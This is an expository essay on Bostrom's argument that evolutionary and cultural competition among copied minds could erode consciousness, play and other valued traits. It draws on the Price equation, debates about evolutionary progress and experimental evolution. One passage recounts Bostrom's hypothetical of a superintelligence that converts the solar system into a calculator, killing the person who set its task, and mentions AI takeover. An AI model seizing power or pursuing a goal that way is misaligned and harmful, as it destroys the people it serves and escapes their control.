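# Evolutionary and Cultural Drift as an Existential Risk: Could Consciousness, Play and Other Valued Traits Be Lost?

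## The claim and the ideas behind it

The existential risk from evolutionary and cultural drift is that intelligent life survives and prospers but loses what people value about it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of the future's potential value, and drift threatens the second kind of loss. After such drift, a civilisation could be far richer and more intelligent than the present one, and still growing, yet contain little or nothing that anyone alive today would care about.

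The best-known version of the idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes a wealthy society full of complex structures, some of them much smarter than anything that exists now, in which no being has a welfare that matters morally. Bostrom objects to this future because its machines would lack phenomenal consciousness, meaning they would have no experiences. He does not object to machines replacing biological humans as such, since he thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or on silicon. In a milder version, the inhabitants are conscious but spend their whole existence on repetitive work, and humour, love, games, art and friendship have disappeared.

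Bostrom proposes that competition could cause either result, even if nobody wants it. His argument relies on a few ideas from biology that apply to more than animals.

### Selection, fitness and chance

Natural selection is the change in a population that occurs because some heritable variants leave more copies or descendants than others. Members of the population must differ (variation), offspring must resemble their parents (heredity), and the differences must affect how many descendants each member leaves. The biologist Richard Lewontin and others proposed conditions like these, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* lists as variation, inheritance and reproduction. Genes are one way to meet the conditions, but a computer program that people copy and alter can also meet them.

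Fitness is the rate at which a type leaves copies or descendants in a given environment. Calling a type fit does not imply that it is valuable. Bostrom gives the example of a plague that kills every mammal. The pathogens would have proved fitter, but the outcome would not be good.

Small differences in fitness compound. If two types start out in equal numbers and one leaves 1 per cent fewer copies in each round of reproduction, the fitter type outnumbers the other by about 150 to one after 500 rounds. If both were multiplying quickly, the less fit type may be far more numerous than when it started and still be a tiny share of the whole.

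A type's fitness also depends on its surroundings, which can change faster than inherited dispositions do. Bostrom observes that people who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate all the sperm or eggs they could, but hardly anyone does. Human desires evolved before sperm banks and contraception existed, and because a human generation takes at least 15 years, selection has had little time to change them.

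Random drift is change in the frequency of variants through chance. Some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others for reasons unconnected with the variant they carry, so the variant's share wanders. The McCoy Lab's *Genetic drift* draws the contrast with selection this way: selection makes a beneficial variant more likely to spread, while drift has no consistent direction. (Philosophers of biology agree on surprisingly little beyond that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift*, even the question of what drift is has become controversial.)

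The effect of drift depends heavily on population size. In the simplest textbook model, each of the N members of a new generation copies a parent picked at random. If half the parents have some trait, its share in the next generation will typically differ from one half by about 0.5 divided by the square root of N, which is 5 percentage points in a population of a hundred and 0.05 points in a population of a million. Chance can therefore soon remove a harmless trait from a small population, but it would take an extremely long time to do so in a very large one.

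### Copied behaviour and copied minds

Culture also evolves, because people copy behaviour, beliefs and norms from one another, and the ones copied more often become more common. Some writers call the copied item a "meme", by analogy with the gene. Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) gives the example of the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control and passes on to its children the belief that high fertility is a sign of divine blessing. The average Hutterite woman has nine children, and the sect has grown even though many members leave.

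Beliefs can also spread by persuasion, so a belief can succeed even if its holders have few children. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose supporters pledge not to have children, could in principle grow for a long time by recruitment. The economist Robin Hanson once doubted that culture could escape biological pressure indefinitely. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) reasoned that if people inherit, through genes or upbringing, their receptiveness to ideas from outside the family, then selection can act on that receptiveness too. He now worries about norms that change without enough selection to correct them, a process he calls cultural drift.

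The scenarios that started the debate depend heavily on uploads, which are minds run on computers by emulating particular brains. The technology is hypothetical, but Bostrom sketches how it might work. Technicians would freeze a brain, slice it thinly and scan the slices. Software would then turn the scans into a map of the neurons and the strength of each connection between them, and a large enough computer would run the result. Hanson compares this to moving a program onto a new kind of machine. A programmer can do that without understanding how the program works, as long as they understand the language it is written in. For a brain, the "language" is the behaviour of small units such as synapses and cells.

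Hanson expected some people to doubt that an upload would feel anything, but pointed out that an accurate upload would at least act as if it did.

Uploads matter to the evolutionary argument because someone could copy them. A machine reads the state of one upload and writes it to new hardware, producing two identical minds that grow apart as their experiences differ. The copy can start work at once, without childhood or schooling, and can make further copies. Bostrom thinks such a population might double in days or less. Heredity would also be nearly perfect, because a copy starts with all of the original's values, whereas a human child picks up only some of its parents'. Hanson concluded that the evolution of values, which has been too slow to keep up with modern history, would catch up and become a powerful force again.

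The change could also be fast because uploads and machine intelligences that could foresee which traits would lose out might edit themselves in advance, as Bostrom (2002) noted in *Existential Risks*. They would then change before the competition they foresaw took place.

### How a valued trait disappears

Selection can work against a trait. Bostrom imagines uploads that stop doing their own arithmetic because they can rent a specialised module for it. An upload that insists on doing its own sums pays a little more for the same result, earns a little less, and can afford fewer copies of itself. If the same holds for language and personal decisions, selection favours the uploads that outsource the most mental work.

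Selection can also stop maintaining a trait that it used to support. Peacocks keep their large tails because peahens prefer them, and peahens prefer them because only a healthy bird can grow one. Biologists call such a tail a costly signal, meaning a display that reliably indicates a quality because it is hard to produce without that quality. Some human accomplishments, perhaps including wit and music, may likewise exist partly because they attract mates. Minds that reproduce by copying would have no mates to attract, so selection would no longer maintain these traits for that reason.

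A trait that loses its support does not vanish until something removes it. In animals, accumulated mutations can do this, but uploads could check each copy against the original and keep errors close to zero. A sense of humour that used no computing time might therefore last indefinitely in a population that had no use for it. If it did use computing time, selection would work against it. The survival of valued traits therefore depends a good deal on how much computing time they need, which nobody yet knows.

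Finally, a trait can change for reasons unrelated to selection. Bostrom raises the possibility that a mind's basic preferences could "drift in unexpected ways" when it installs or learns new capacities. For example, an upload might enlarge its memory a thousandfold and then find its old friends tedious, even though no rival had outcompeted it. Random drift is also unrelated to selection, but the upload's change would not be random, because the upgrade caused it.

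In the debate about humanity's long-run future, "drift" covers all of these, which can confuse readers who know the word from population genetics. "Random drift" and "cultural drift" are the narrower terms. Actual cases would often combine several of these processes. The upgraded upload's indifference to friendship arose without selection, but if it left more hours for paid work, selection could then spread it to most of the population.

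### Ending with a whimper

Bostrom's 2002 paper defined existential risks as those whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The damage must be permanent, so a few centuries of joyless toil followed by a recovery would not count, though they would be terrible.

Bostrom sorted the risks into four groups. Bangs are relatively sudden extinctions, through accident or malice. In a crunch, people survive but never get beyond roughly the human condition. In a shriek, an advanced "posthuman" civilisation appears but realises only a very narrow band of what would have been possible and desirable. In a whimper, named after the last line of T. S. Eliot's "The Hollow Men", an advanced civilisation arises but develops, gradually and irrevocably, until the things we value have disappeared or survive only to a minuscule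 degree. The first whimper on his list is the erosion of values by evolution.

A nuclear war or an engineered virus destroys people along with whatever they value. The evolutionary whimper involves no such disaster. Output rises throughout, and each step may be a reasonable purchase by someone who needs to do their accounts. Bostrom leaves out futures in which evolution makes life simpler or less intelligent, because he wants to show that things could go wrong even while complexity keeps increasing.

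The evolutionary whimper also differs from the risk of a single AI seizing power. In Bostrom's 2002 example of that risk, a superintelligence told to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. That catastrophe comes from one agent with a badly chosen goal, whereas the whimper needs many agents, none of them in control, whose individual goals need not look dangerous. An AI that took over completely would end the competition that drives the whimper. Bostrom's own remedy, a "singleton" or world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, relies on the same effect.

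The process could be slow and still need early attention. Bostrom warned that near-term choices might put civilisation on a path to this outcome, and that such a process could be hard or impossible to stop once it began.

### Where the argument came from

In June 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species* appeared, Samuel Butler speculated about the evolution of machines in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, which he signed Cellarius. He proposed that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes plants and animals. He found "rudimentary organs" in some machines, parts that no longer have a function but show what the machine descended from. Butler expected machines to succeed humanity as the ruling race, and he described their freedom from ambition, jealousy and regret as a kind of perfection. He did not ask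 whether they would also lack love and laughter. He ended the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine.

The modern argument owes more to Hanson. His 1994 essay on uploads described competition between copies eliminating "frills", by which he meant consumption that does not pay for itself in long-term productivity. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) applied similar reasoning to space, asking who would be at the front of an expanding wave of colonists if nobody could enforce claims to unoccupied stars. His answer was whoever kept up the highest average speed, whatever most of the colonists' ancestors had wanted. The argument assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, and that colonies are free to act on them.

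Bostrom commented on a draft of the 1998 paper, and Hanson commented on Bostrom's. They drew different conclusions from much the same mechanism. Hanson expected wages to fall steeply in a world of uploads but total wealth to rise. He thought nearly everyone could be better off if governments allowed the change or, at worst, taxed it.

A draft of *The Future of Human Evolution* circulated in May 2001. Bostrom (2001) shared *Existential Risks* on a mailing list the same month, and an appendix to the published version sets out the evolutionary argument in eleven steps. *The Future of Human Evolution*, the fuller paper, came out in 2004 in *Death and Anti-Death*, a collection edited by Charles Tandy. Bostrom described it that year as an essay that had been lying around half-written since 2001.

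Bostrom presents all this as a possibility, not a prediction. He calls the eleven steps a "suggestive narrative" rather than a proof, and concludes only that a whimper may follow if no singleton forms and future competition does not favour the activities we value. In the 2004 paper, he says there is no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that competition will turn out that way. He is arguing against the confident assumption that evolution will keep producing better things because it has done so up to now, and two believable scenarios in which it does not are enough to cast doubt on that assumption.

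Michael Wilson, an early reader, went further in a mailing-list reply, *Re: The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), asserting that an intelligent agent built around human-style subjective experience would be substantially less efficient than one without it. If that were established, we should expect consciousness to be lost under open competition. Wilson argued from general ideas about rationality and offered no experimental evidence.

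Calling the scenarios speculative is a limited criticism of Bostrom's position, because he agrees that they are. A stronger reply would need reasons to think that consciousness and play will remain useful enough to survive evolutionary competition. A bare possibility is also hard to turn into a policy, and Bostrom's two papers differ somewhat in tone on this point. In 2002 he wrote that the evolutionary whimper appeared to have "significant probability" and should weigh heavily in long-term strategy, but he gave no figure for it. That paper's often-quoted estimate, that it would be misguided to go below 25 per cent, is for existential disasters of every kind combined.

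## Does evolution tend towards what people value?

Bostrom calls the belief that evolution will go on improving things the Panglossian view, after Dr Pangloss, the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best. People who expect future evolution to go well, whether in genes, ideas or machines, are extrapolating from an impressive record. Life on Earth started with unconscious single cells and went on to produce animals with minds, language and reason. Over the past few centuries, cultural and technical change has given billions of people longer lives and more freedom to enjoy them.

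Bostrom objects that past progress may have been luck, and that even a nearly inevitable trend could stop, because nothing guarantees that its causes will continue. Most of his paper develops the second objection. He gives the luck objection only a page, but if it is right, it removes most of the evidence for the Panglossian view.

### Why our own success is weak evidence

Suppose that on 99.9 per cent of the planets where life emerges, it dies out before any creature can wonder where it came from. Creatures on the remaining 0.1 per cent would look back on a long history of survival and growing intelligence, as people on Earth do. Bostrom calls this an observation selection effect, because creatures able to study their planet's history exist only where life survived long enough to produce them.

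On a pessimistic hypothesis, 1 living planet in 1,000 produces intelligent observers, while on an optimistic one, 999 in 1,000 do. If the two start with even odds, finding a civilisation on a randomly chosen living planet would make the optimistic hypothesis 999 times as likely as the pessimistic one, and most people would consider the matter settled. But Earth isn't a randomly chosen planet, because anyone who asks the question is bound to find that their own planet produced observers. That finding has a probability of 1 on both hypotheses, so it leaves the odds even.

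This does not show that our past was lucky. It shows that the bare fact of having got here cannot distinguish luck from near-inevitability.

Even that conclusion depends on a disputed rule of reasoning. Some philosophers accept the self-indication assumption, which holds that a person should treat their own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Out of a million living planets, 999,000 have observers under the optimistic hypothesis and 1,000 under the pessimistic one, so the assumption restores the full 999-to-1 advantage. Bostrom rejects it, partly because it would let a philosopher conclude, without observing the universe, that it must contain an enormous number of people. If he is wrong, the Panglossian view regains its evidence about the past, but its defenders still need a reason to expect the trend to continue.

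The selection effect also covers only what observers needed to exist. Humans needed ancestors with eyes and growing brains, but did not need to share a planet with octopuses, dolphins and crows. If intelligence, or something like it, evolved repeatedly in lineages that did not lead to us, our own existence does not explain that so easily. Bostrom accepts that a careful study of the details of evolutionary history might overcome this problem, but leaves that study to others. Biologists and writers on biology had been arguing about those details for some time.

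### Gould's wall and Wright's arms races

The best-known opponent of the idea of evolutionary progress was the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. His 1994 paper *The Evolution of Life on the Earth* described natural selection as a principle of local adaptation, which fits organisms to the places where they live but does not improve them in general. Gould accepted that the most complex organisms alive today are more complex than any that lived three billion years ago, but he argued that this would happen even if evolution had no upward tendency.

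For reasons of chemistry, life began near the lower limit of complexity, which Gould calls the "left wall". A lineage that starts there can become more complex but has almost no room to become simpler, so random change spreads lineages towards greater complexity. He later compared the process to a drunk staggering along a pavement between a wall and a gutter, who ends up in the gutter without having any preference for it.

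A coin-flipping model reproduces the effect. In it, 1,000 lineages start at a complexity of zero, and each moves up or down one unit at random at every step, except that a lineage at zero can only move up. After 100 steps the average complexity is about 8 and the most complex lineage is probably above 30, even though lineages above zero were always equally likely to move up or down. Most lineages are still near zero. Gould thought the real history of life looked like this, because bacteria have been the most common form of life since the earliest fossils.

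He added that the evolution of humans depended on many accidents. If an asteroid had not struck the Earth 65 million years ago, dinosaurs would probably still dominate and mammals would still be insignificant. If one small group of fishes had not evolved fin bones strong enough to bear weight on land, vertebrates might never have left the water. Life also remained almost entirely single-celled for the first five sixths of its history, which would be surprising if complexity were a great advantage.

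(Gould was less sceptical about how life began. Fossil cells appear in nearly the oldest rocks that could preserve them, and he took this as a sign that life's origin was predictable. The observation selection effect weakens that inference too. If it usually takes billions of years to get from cells to observers, observers will tend to find that life on their planet started early, however rarely it starts at all.)

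The journalist Robert Wright (1999) criticized this view in a *New Yorker* essay adapted from his book *Nonzero*. Gould had argued that if organisms adapt to their local environments, and those environments change at random as seas rise and climates cool, evolution should change direction at random too. Wright replied that an organism's environment consists largely of other organisms, and that once those become more complex, for whatever reason, adapting to them pushes evolution in a consistent direction.

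Wright's favourite example is the bombardier beetle, which mixes chemicals from two compartments in its body into a scalding spray to defend itself against animals that had evolved to eat beetles. Skunks and one species of mouse have since evolved ways of making the beetle discharge its spray harmlessly before they eat it. Biologists call such a sequence an arms race, and Wright complains that Gould never mentions arms races in his two books on complexity.

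Wright's fossil evidence comes from the palaeoneurologist Harry Jerison, who measured brain size relative to body size in mammal lineages spanning tens of millions of years. In North America, relative brain size rose strongly in both carnivores and the herbivores they hunted. It hardly rose in comparable South American herbivores, which faced no such predators.

Wright also argues that an ability can be very likely to evolve even if any particular species that has it is not. He agrees that *Homo sapiens* might easily never have existed. But flight evolved at least three times and eyes evolved dozens of times, so an accident that wiped out one flying or seeing species would not have prevented flight or sight from existing. He thinks the same is true of intelligence, since tool use, simple signalling and political alliances all appear in species that are only distantly related.

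Wright extends the argument to something that people value for its own sake. Natural selection has many times produced altruism towards relatives and towards partners who return favours. In humans, these forms of altruism involve love and empathy, so he considers it likely that something like those feelings would have appeared eventually. According to Fukuyama, in *Evolution's Hidden Purpose*, a review of *Nonzero*, the book continues this direction into human history, where it should eventually lead to cooperation on a planetary scale. Wright also notes that the process depends on death and suffering, and that love can lead people to hate the enemies of those they love.

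Wright's best evidence comes from animals outside our own ancestry, where the observation selection effect matters least. His appeal to three million years of steady brain growth in the human line is much weaker, because any creatures able to discuss the question would have to find something similar in their past.

Jerison's comparison poses a problem for the Panglossian view, however. Brains grew where predators and prey were competing but hardly grew elsewhere. If that competition explains the growth, the trend towards larger brains might not continue under a different kind of competition. Wright gives reasons why love and cunning benefited social mammals. Minds that copy themselves and trade with strangers through audited contracts would live under different conditions, so we would have to check whether those reasons still apply.

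### Driven and passive trends

Biologists have tried to settle the disagreement with data. The usual terms come from Daniel McShea, whose 1994 definitions appear in the review *Evolutionary Trends*. A trend is driven if the forces on most lineages push the same way. It is passive if lineages move in both directions and the average rises only because of a lower limit like Gould's wall.

Researchers can distinguish passive from driven trends by looking at the simplest members of a group. In a passive trend, maximum complexity rises while the minimum stays near its lower bound, whereas in a driven trend both rise. By that test, the trend across life as a whole looks passive, since bacteria are still here. But a driven trend can exist within one branch, and researchers can look for it by comparing ancestors with their descendants. If increases in complexity clearly outnumber decreases, the trend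 is probably driven.

Early results supported Gould. In his 1994 essay he cited McShea's work on mammal backbones and George Boyajian's on ammonite shells, neither of which found any tendency towards greater complexity. Later studies of much the same material have complicated this. In *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals* (2023), Li, Brinkworth and colleagues counted vertebrae in 1,136 living species and measured how evenly each spine was divided among its regions. They used the family tree to estimate the values for extinct ancestors and found a trend towards greater complexity, in which lineages with high values tended to produce descendants with still higher ones.

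Jones, Angielczyk and Pierce (2019), in *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity*, used fossils but covered far fewer species: 15 extinct relatives of mammals and 35 living mammals. Of the seven models they fitted to the data, a random walk and a steady upward trend fit worst. In the best model, complexity settled around one level and then jumped to a higher one at two points in the family tree. They suggest that a more active metabolism may have prompted the change. *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria* (2020) reports a driven rise in genome complexity among bacteria, which Gould treated as the fixed point of his distribution.

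The evidence supports driven increases in complexity in some groups, but not a universal drive. However, these studies all measure the number and variety of an organism's parts, such as the distinct regions of a spine, which people don't value for their own sake. Complexity can also rise without being useful. Under what McShea and Robert Brandon call the zero-force evolutionary law, repeated parts such as vertebrae tend to become different from one another by chance unless something keeps them alike. Showing that evolution favours what people value therefore requires a further argument that the valued trait itself will spread, and biologists have a precise accounting tool for this.

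### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist who had worked on the Manhattan Project before he took up evolutionary theory, derived the equation around 1970. It breaks down the change in the average of any measurable trait from one generation to the next:

$$\Delta \bar z = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z) + \operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, defines the terms as follows.

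- $z$ is the value of the trait in a given parent. It can be a quantity, such as hours of play per day, or simply 1 for "has the trait" and 0 for "lacks it". In the second case its average, $\bar z$, is the share of the population with the trait.
- $\Delta \bar z$ is the average among the offspring minus the average among the parents.
- $w$ is the parent's relative fitness: its lineage's share of the offspring divided by its own share of the parents. Relative fitness always averages 1.
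- $\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)$ is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is the average of $w$ times $z$ minus the product of their separate averages. It is positive if parents with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. This is the selection term.
- $\Delta z$ is the difference between a parent and its own offspring. $\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)$ averages this difference over all parents, counting each in proportion to its fitness. This is the transmission term, which covers mutation, faulty copying, teaching and anything else that makes offspring systematically unlike their parents.

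The offspring average is the average of $w(z + \Delta z)$, because each parent contributes offspring in proportion to $w$. Because $w$ averages 1, subtracting the parents' average gives the two terms.

If 90 per cent of a population has a valued trait and its carriers leave 5 per cent fewer copies than everyone else, the selection term is about −0.0047, which lowers the trait's share to roughly 89.5 per cent after one generation. If 1 in 100 of the carriers' offspring also fails to inherit the trait, the transmission term is about −0.009, nearly twice as large. While a trait is common, a small rate of failed inheritance can reduce its share more than a larger competitive handicap, because selection depends on variation and there is little variation when nearly everyone is alike. In an evenly split population, the same 5 per cent handicap would reduce the trait's share by 1.3 percentage points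 in a generation.

Critics have long complained that the Price equation is empty. Matthijs van Veelen and his colleagues compared it to a footballer saying that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner agrees that the equation is an identity and predicts nothing by itself, because researchers still have to find out what the fitnesses are. But he replies that the footballer's answer is very useful to a child who does not yet know the aim of the game.

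A trait's average can change because individuals with the trait leave more or fewer copies than others, or because offspring differ from their parents. The average rises if the sum of these two effects is positive and falls if it is negative. Neither effect depends directly on how good the trait is. Kindness, for example, can spread because kind individuals leave more copies or because unkind parents tend to raise kind children. People's preferences can affect whether it spreads, but only by changing who reproduces or what offspring inherit and learn.

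A trait can also covary positively with fitness without doing anything useful. Animal breeders know that a useless feature can spread because it is inherited along with a useful one. A trait can lose this covariance without changing, as the peacock's tail would if peahens stopped caring about it.

The Price equation can be applied to more than genes. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* applies it to language, for example. But the basic derivation assigns each offspring to a single parent, while a person may pick up an accent or a moral conviction from dozens of people. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (2025) tries to relax such assumptions, which limit where the original equation applies.

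### What a 5 per cent handicap does

A loss of half a percentage point in one generation is small, but such losses accumulate. Each generation, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers is multiplied by 0.95. For carriers to fall from 99 per cent of the population to 1 per cent, the ratio must drop from 99:1 to 1:99, a factor of 9,801. This takes about 179 generations, which is the logarithm of 9,801 divided by the logarithm of 1/0.95.

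| Share with the trait | Generations | Time at 25 years each | Time at one day each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 47 | 1,200 years | 47 days |
| 50% | 90 | 2,200 years | 3 months |
| 10% | 132 | 3,300 years | 4 months |
| 1% | 179 | 4,500 years | 6 months |

For humans, then, the decline would take about as long as has passed since the Egyptians built the pyramids, and laws, religions and economies would change many times in that period. At one generation a day, a speed that Bostrom thinks uploads could reach, it would take half a year. At either speed, the decline would be easy to miss during the first quarter of the period, because more than nine tenths of the population would still have the trait. With a smaller handicap, the same decline would take proportionately longer, about 900 generations at 1 per cent.

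The example assumes that the handicap never changes and that offspring always take after their parents. If instead 1 in 100 of the non-carriers' offspring acquired the trait, perhaps by learning it from neighbours, the decline would stop at 20 per cent of the population. If 1 in 20 did, the trait would not decline at all. Celibate monasteries have lasted for centuries in roughly this way, by recruiting other people's children.

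Average fitness, by contrast, rises throughout the example. Before modelling lineages of AI systems in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) reviews the biological theory and derives a famous result of the statistician R. A. Fisher from the Price equation. If the trait $z$ is fitness itself and there is no mutation, average fitness increases each generation by the variance in fitness divided by its average. Variance is never negative, so average fitness never falls. In the 5 per cent example, it climbs from 0.9505 to 0.9995 of the non-carriers' level. Someone who tracked only average fitness would record an improvement in each of the 179 generations, right up to the trait's disappearance.

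Fisher's result is the nearest thing evolutionary theory has to a law of progress, but even fitness increases only under certain conditions. When mutation is frequent, a type with very high fitness may keep producing defective offspring and lose out to a less fit type whose mutants do nearly as well as their parents. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

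### Losing what does not pay

In the purest test of how readily populations shed functions that no longer benefit them, the loss took a few hours. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) tested what would happen to RNA if the only demand on it was to multiply as fast as possible. They put the RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, in a test tube with the enzyme that copies it and a supply of chemical building blocks. After 20 minutes they moved a small sample to a fresh tube and let the copying start again. They made 74 such transfers, and cut the interval in stages from 20 minutes to 5 so that only quickly copied molecules would make it into the next sample.

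After the fourth transfer, the tubes contained no RNA that could produce infectious particles. By the 74th, the RNA molecule had lost 83 per cent of its length. The tube was producing RNA 2.6 times as fast as at the start and, because each molecule was shorter, new molecules 15 times as fast. *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* notes that the final version had lost every gene but kept the sequence that the copying enzyme recognises.

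One of the lost genes had helped to make that enzyme. The RNA no longer needed the gene because the experimenters were supplying the enzyme themselves. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out that, for the same reason, these molecules were not really self-replicating. The experiment shows what happens when a replicator is given nearly everything it needs. When Spiegelman's group later added a chemical that interferes with copying, the RNA evolved resistance to it within 25 transfers, so the system could gain abilities as well as lose them, depending on what was in the tube.

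Living bacteria behave similarly, if more slowly. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* from the same ancestor and gave them glucose as their only sugar. Within 2,000 generations, all twelve had lost the ability to live on another sugar, ribose. *Insertion-sequence-mediated mutations both promote and constrain evolvability* describes how this happened in one population. A short stretch of mobile DNA inserted itself near the ribose genes, and the cell's repair machinery then removed several of those genes. Without those genes, a bacterium grows about 1 to 2 per cent faster on glucose.

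Both terms of the Price equation contributed in this case. About 5 in every 100,000 cells lost the function in each generation, an unusually high mutation rate. Mutation alone, however, would have affected less than a tenth of the population after 2,000 generations. With an added advantage of 1 to 2 per cent, mutants should make up 99 per cent of the population in roughly 500 to 1,000 generations. Selection caused most of the loss, although mutation sped it up by supplying mutants early on.

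Tom Ray, an ecologist, saw the same thing in software. Around 1990 he built Tierra, a virtual computer in which short programs copied themselves, occasionally with errors, and competed for memory and processor time. The first program, which he wrote himself, was 80 instructions long. Shorter programs took less time to copy and soon spread. Some, at 45 instructions, had lost their copying code and ran their neighbours' instead. Ray eventually found programs only 22 instructions long that could copy themselves without this help. Small programs had an advantage when every program received the same processor time, but not when Ray allotted time in proportion to length.

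These cases are not reliable previews of the future. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* explains that laboratory environments are usually much simpler than natural ones, so many genes that are useful in a gut or a pond become superfluous in a flask. A richer environment would preserve more of them. The cases also lack the growing complexity of Bostrom's scenarios. A stripped-down RNA molecule supports his premise that competition removes functions that give no net advantage, but not his claim that this can happen while the system as a whole becomes more complex.

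### Losses amid growing complexity

Selection can build complexity when complexity aids reproduction. Avida is a descendant of Tierra in which programs get extra processor time for performing logical operations on numbers. In 2003 Lenski, Charles Ofria and two colleagues started with a program that could copy itself but perform no logical operations, to see whether its descendants would evolve the hardest of nine, which tests whether two numbers match bit by bit. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations when they also rewarded the simpler operations, but in none of 50 when they rewarded only the hardest. The complex operation arose by reusing parts that had first spread because they performed simpler functions.

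*Environmental Influence on the Evolution of Morphological Complexity in Machines* reports a similar result for virtual creatures selected for how far they could travel across icy terrain. Their bodies tended to become more complex as they evolved to travel farther.

Both experiments count against the idea that digital evolution must end in tiny, stupid programs. They give little support to the Panglossian view, because the experimenters chose what to reward. Avida's programs became good at logic because performing logic operations gained them extra processor time. If some of them had also had an ability that used processor time but brought no reward, nothing in the set-up would have protected it.

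Evidence of a trait disappearing inside a system that stays complex comes from biology. In *Experimental Evolution of Metabolic Dependency in Bacteria*, D'Souza and Kost (2016) grew *E. coli* in a medium that contained amino acids, which the bacteria can normally make for themselves. In fewer than 2,000 generations, almost every population had evolved strains that could no longer make some of them. Such strains were much rarer in populations grown without added amino acids. They concluded that selection had favoured the loss whenever the amino acids were available from outside. This resembles Bostrom's example of an upload that stops doing arithmetic because it can rent a module, although the bacteria lost nothing that people value.

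Populations of the Mexican cavefish *Astyanax mexicanus* that live in dark caves have lost their sight, a trait most people value, while their relatives in nearby rivers see normally. *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish* measured how much energy the river form uses for sight. The eyes and the visual part of the brain account for 15 per cent of resting metabolism in a 1-gram fish, and 5 per cent in an 8.5-gram fish, whose eyes and brain are smaller relative to its body. In a cave with little food, a young fish that did not need this energy for sight would have a considerable advantage.

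It is less certain that food was scarce. According to *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*, a 2023 review, few studies have checked, and Charles Breder, who probably watched these fish in their caves more than anyone else, doubted that they lacked food. Mutations might simply have accumulated in genes that selection no longer maintained. The eyes may also have shrunk as a side effect of changes that made the fish better at living in the dark. Cavefish have more taste buds than their river relatives and a keener sense of movement in the water, and some of the same developmental genes affect both jaws and eyes.

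## Would play and leisure survive among copied minds?

Play and leisure use resources, so they could disappear from a population of copied minds if they stopped improving fitness, much as sight may have disappeared from cavefish. In Bostrom's "All-Work-And-No-Fun" scenario, the milder of his two, minds remain conscious, but fitness comes to depend entirely on dull, relentless work, such as "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". People enjoy dancing, philosophy, parenting and sport for their own sake because the taste for them was adaptive in the past, and Bostrom sees no good reason to be confident that it will stay adaptive.

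The argument has four main premises.

1. Copying a mind is quick and cheap.
2. Nobody limits how many copies a mind may make.
3. Resources grow more slowly than the number of minds can.
4. A mind that spends time on play produces less than it otherwise would.

If minds can be copied cheaply and without restriction while resources grow slowly, average income falls until it only covers the cost of staying in existence. If play reduces output, minds that play can then no longer earn enough to survive, and minds that don't play replace them. This requires some minds to be willing to give up play and their copies to inherit that willingness. Bostrom thinks we can safely assume that some would be willing, since at least a few people alive today would happily give up leisure if it let them make more copies of themselves.

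### From copying to subsistence

Suppose that a population of uploads can double every day, while the economy doubles every 30 days. If income per upload starts at $y_0$, then after $t$ days it is

$$y(t) = y_0 \cdot \frac{2^{t/30}}{2^{t}}$$

because the economy has grown by a factor of $2^{t/30}$ and the number of uploads sharing it by a factor of $2^{t}$. If each upload starts with a thousand times what it costs to run, the surplus is gone in just over 10 days. Starting a million times above cost only extends this to about 21 days.

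After that, the population can't keep doubling daily, because each upload needs a computer and someone has to pay for it. Its growth slows to that of the economy, which doubles monthly, and average income stays at the cost of running a mind, which is the subsistence condition. As long as the population can grow faster than the economy, the exact figures affect only how soon the subsistence condition arrives.

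New uploads would also work, so the economy would grow much faster than it does today. In *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about a society of uploads, or "ems", Hanson expects it to double every few weeks. He bases this partly on how long present-day factories take to produce their own mass in new machines. But uploads could copy themselves faster than factories could build the computers, power stations and cooling systems they need. Bostrom points out that a government that guaranteed every copy a minimum income, without limiting copying, would soon go bankrupt.

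Expanding into space would not solve the problem. If colonists spread outwards at the speed of light, the new territory they reach each year grows with the square of the time since departure. Bostrom assumes that available resources grow roughly the same way. After 1,000 years of expansion, resources would then take another 414 years to double, and after 10,000 years they would take another 4,140. If resources instead grew with the total volume of space occupied, which increases with the cube of time, the figures would be 260 and 2,600 years. In either case, a population with a fixed doubling time, however long, would eventually outgrow its resources.

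*This is the Dream Time*, an essay on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, makes a similar argument about wealth. Even if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10<sup>3000</sup> in a million years. Our galaxy has around 10<sup>70</sup> atoms, and Hanson doubts that anyone could get that much value out of them. Income growth must therefore slow eventually, and from then on any group that keeps multiplying makes itself or someone else poorer.

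Some people could be much richer than the average, however. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, population pressure brings everyone down to subsistence if new minds draw their resources from a common pool. If parents have to pay for each copy themselves, a family that makes few copies can stay rich. In his 1994 essay, Hanson likewise expected people with shares and land to grow richer without working, even though their wages would fall. They could presumably spend their time however they liked.

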